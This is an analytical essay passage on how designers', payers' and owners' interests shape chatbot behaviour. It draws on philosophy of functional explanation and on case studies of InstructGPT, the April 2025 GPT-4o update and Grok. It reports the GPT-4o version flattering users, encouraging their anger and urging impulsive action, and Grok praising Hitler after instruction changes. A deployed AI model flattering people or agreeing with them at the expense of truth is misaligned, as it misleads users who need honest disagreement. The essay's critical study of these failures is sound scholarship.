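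The example helps Cohen less than it seems to. Darwinians didn't understand inheritance, but they had natural selection, which explains how an advantage in flying could make hollow bones more common. Elster was asking Marxists for an equivalent mechanism. Cohen's reply would be stronger if there were many similar cases, for example if public laboratories in several countries kept funding whatever machines suited the largest producers, across many crops, and dropped projects that suited small ones. We would then have reason to believe in a mechanism before anyone had found it. Schwartz (1993) argues that Elster's view of explanation provides a better defence of functional explanations than Cohen's, which relies on general laws.

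Ylikoski points out that functional explanations explain why something persists, not how it began. The growers' interests could explain why a university continued working on harvesters for 20 years, even if the work started because one engineer liked the problem.

### How an interest can select a design

Competition can select a design even if nobody understands why it succeeds, as in Dafoe's theory. Ylikoski warns that theorists can't just assume this happens, because selection must be strong enough and have had enough time. Tomato growing probably meets both conditions, with thousands of competing growers and more than a decade of decline. Chatbots are a less clear case because a few laboratories make the leading models, change their training methods often and can cover losses with investors' money. An unprofitable objective may therefore survive for years.

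Funders can steer research without persuading researchers to share their aims. Ylikoski discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's suggestion that military money changed which questions physicists regard as worth asking. The armed forces wanted weapons, and many physicists may just have wanted to do physics, so neither side was trying to change those questions. Ylikoski accepts that such an explanation could be correct, but says Hacking gives little idea of what physics would have been like without the money. The Air Force's effect on machine tools is easier to judge because record-playback actually existed as an alternative.

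Managers can have the same effect through the work they approve. MacKenzie studied the only group in Britain working on statistical theory at the start of the twentieth century. Its leaders, Francis Galton and then Karl Pearson, were committed to eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by influencing who had children. MacKenzie argued that their commitment explained the group's approach to measuring statistical association, even if its members cared only about mathematical puzzles or their careers. Ylikoski calls this *intentional filtering*, because leaders select work that suits their goals, though the people doing it may have other goals. He also thinks eugenics can explain rather few details of the statistics.

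A company that tests changes on its users can filter designs in the same way. Suppose engineers propose 20 changes to a chatbot, all meant to make its answers clearer. By chance, ten raise the number of people who come back the next day by 1 percent each, and the other ten lower it by 1 percent each. If a manager launches only the ten that raise it, the number goes up by about 10 percent (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10). The chatbot has become more habit-forming, although no engineer intended this.

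Professional training could shape what researchers pursue without a manager directing them. Ylikoski describes a model of scientific careers in which researchers may have any motives, but those whose work doesn't earn credibility lose their resources or learn to do work that does. This might explain why university researchers with no company funding still pursue average accuracy. But training passes on a profession's standards whomever they suit, so it would connect accuracy with a company's interest only if those standards already favoured companies.

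A practice can also sustain itself without benefiting anyone. Cohen imagined an air force whose suicide flights inspire reckless young people to enlist, which supplies pilots for more flights. A chatbot's flattery could persist in a similar way if users rated it highly and developers trained on those ratings, even if the users were worse off and the company gained nothing.

### Adding interests to the matrix

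Murray-Rust and colleagues provide a useful matrix for organising the evidence about language models. It has a row for each layer of a system, including the training text, fine-tuning, *system prompt* (standing instructions from the developer) and conversation with the user. The columns cover the creators, the intended behaviour and the actual behaviour. In the fine-tuning row, for example, the creators include annotators and safety teams, and the intended behaviour may appear in a published specification. The actual behaviour may include *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth.

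They also notice that public information about creators mostly concerns people in weaker positions, such as annotators, while companies describe themselves in terms of abstract values. It is therefore easier to find out where an annotator lives than why a manager approved a model. Outsiders supply most of the evidence about what the systems do.

The matrix needs a fourth column, for interests, because the other three don't show who benefits. C4's makers meant to remove offensive pages but also removed much harmless writing, which doesn't seem to have benefited anyone. The health software that predicted cost was useful to buyers who wanted to forecast spending, but it disadvantaged Black patients, apparently without its designers intending it.

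An objective serves a group's interest if the group does better under it than under an alternative the designers could actually have used. The philosopher James Robert Brown objected that interests can never explain a choice between theories, because infinitely many imaginable theories would serve the same interest equally well. Ylikoski, following the sociologist David Bloor, answers that people choose among the few alternatives they have, so an interest can explain why they preferred one of these to another, even if something better was imaginable.

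Three chatbots illustrate how differently the columns can line up.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Grok (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | OpenAI researchers and about 40 contractors | OpenAI staff | xAI staff, under Elon Musk |
| Payers | Customers building products on OpenAI's models | Subscribers and investors | Subscribers and investors |
| Users | The customers and the people who use their products | About 500 million people a week | People who ask it questions, many of them on X |
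| Others affected | People who read the text or whom it describes | Users' families and friends | People Grok writes about, and readers of its public posts |

### InstructGPT and its forty contractors

OpenAI used a reward model to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers are unusually frank about whose preferences the model learned. They list the contractors who rated the answers, themselves, and the customers whose requests they used for training, and they don't claim to have aligned the model with human values in general.

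The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI selected them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a test. The researchers then wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Because OpenAI intentionally filtered for agreement, the contractors' later agreement with the researchers is weak evidence that other people would have agreed.

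InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. They could have tested this by giving the same contractors different instructions and training a second model.

Even this selected group agreed on only about 73 percent of comparisons. If they had split in the same proportion on every comparison, the split would have been roughly 84 to 16, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison. With that split, about one label in six would record the minority's choice, and no one could tell from the data which ones.

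Customers influenced InstructGPT in a different way, through requests that determined which tasks it practised. OpenAI at first took most of these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The researchers point out that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want. Contractors couldn't see where an answer would appear, so they couldn't tell whether a helpful answer served the customer or the customer's users.

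Compared with GPT-3, the available alternative, InstructGPT clearly served OpenAI's customers. The researchers found that this training made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. The reinforcement learning for the largest model also used less than 2 percent as much computing as training GPT-3. Users benefited too when they wanted what the customer wanted. What other people gained or lost is harder to judge because the researchers did not collect their preferences.

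The researchers, who were in a position to know the market, also expected competition to limit what developers would do for others' benefit. They used the term *alignment tax* for the loss of ability that can come with training a model to behave as people intend, and warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. The same warning would apply to a technique that protected users well but made the product less capable.

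### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

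For example, suppose an honest answer normally scores 0.3 points more than a flattering one, and two changes each reduce that difference by 0.2 points. The honest answer still scores 0.1 points higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher and training begins to favour it.

The model could become sycophantic without anyone at OpenAI wanting it to. The Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, explicitly discouraged flattery. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. OpenAI launched the model based on that trial and later called the decision "the wrong call".

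Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to this summary, the company overruled concerns from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone when tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI's account emphasises instead that users liked the model. People who like a chatbot may have got what they wanted, but a company that needs to grow has its own reason to care whether they return.

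The Decoder reports that OpenAI was under intense economic pressure and that in October 2025 it wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. This shows that growth mattered to the company, but the target came six months after the update, so it is only indirect evidence about the decision in April.

The new reward served OpenAI's interest in popularity, at least for a few days, and gave many users answers they enjoyed, but it worked against users who needed someone to disagree with them. But the update can't have caused all of the harm. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, before the update, company leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI also says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

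OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The withdrawal is evidence against the view that the company simply keeps whatever makes people come back. But its interests may still have played a part, since it may have expected the scandal to harm it more than the update helped.

The milder agreeableness that existed before April would be a better test of a functional explanation, because it had lasted. If it lasted because it brought people back, less agreeable versions should have done worse in trials, and managers should have rejected them for that reason. The other possibility is that it lasted because nobody was measuring it, in which case the sycophancy tests OpenAI promised to add should have been enough to remove most of it. The company's records of rejected versions could probably show which explanation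 is right.

### Grok and its owner's aims

Outsiders can compare Grok's answers with what its owner said he wanted. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has said Grok should seek the truth as far as possible, and has publicly complained when its answers seemed too left-wing to him. In early July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. The company deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised, blaming instructions that had led Grok to imitate the tone of the people it was answering.

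Two days later, a user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next day, Grok was naming low birth rates, a long-standing worry of Musk's. That September, Stuart Thompson and colleagues reported in The New York Times that they had put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its system prompt. By 11 July, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues.

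This is strong evidence that an owner can change what a chatbot says within days, too fast for new training text to explain it. But the control was imprecise, since Musk presumably didn't want Grok to praise Hitler or move left on social issues. The later tests in which Grok still leaned slightly left also suggest that his wishes had a limited effect.

xAI has not published Grok's full training objective, so the evidence is about its instructions. They served Musk's interest in spreading his opinions more clearly than they served subscribers who wanted accurate answers, or investors who had to live with the scandal. Market selection alone would not predict this. An owner who is rich enough can keep a design that pleases him even if it loses customers, although nobody outside the company knows whether this one did.

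### When members of the public help to write the rules

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI conceded that a single default can't match every preference among 500 million weekly users. A laboratory could still ask more people what its default should be.

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements, and researchers turned those with broad support into a *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own answers. About half of its ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

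Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. It was more likely to recast a contentious subject in positive terms than to refuse to answer. The two models had similar political leanings.

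Because the two models otherwise had similar training, this is good evidence that changing who writes the rules can change a model. The change was modest, partly because the procedure favoured statements that people with different opinions could all support and left out divisive ones, such as those about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. Anthropic's researchers also chose the participants and combined their statements into principles. But Anthropic did use a principle about disability rights from the project in the constitution of Claude 3, a commercial product.

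OpenAI published a similar exercise, called collective alignment, in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their rankings with the Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed with the Spec. OpenAI revised the Spec where it accepted participants' objections, and rejected or postponed other changes. Public input therefore changed the written rules, but this is weaker evidence about how models behave, because they don't always follow such rules. Murray-Rust and colleagues therefore list the project in the column for what creators intend, and cite research in which models commonly failed to follow their constitutions.

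### Does it matter who owns the model?

None of these consultations changed who owned the company. The owners could still choose the questions and the participants, decide which suggestions to adopt, and stop asking at any time. The participants had no vote on how the company made money or when it released a model, so a critic of private ownership could reasonably conclude that the public had given the company free advice. In Feenberg's terms, the managers kept their operational autonomy.

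The reply is that people can gain power over a technology without owning it, as the metalworkers at Kongsberg did when they edited their machines' programs. Changing the owner also wouldn't solve every problem. A publicly owned laboratory could have trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings and got the same flattery, since the raters would have enjoyed it just as much.

This is right about ownership, but the Norwegian workers had a negotiated right to take part in decisions, which participants in the consultations lacked. OpenAI's own rules already discouraged flattery when it launched its flattering update. The launch would probably have gone ahead even if a public assembly had written the same rule. An assembly with the right to delay the launch until someone had tested the model for sycophancy might have stopped it.
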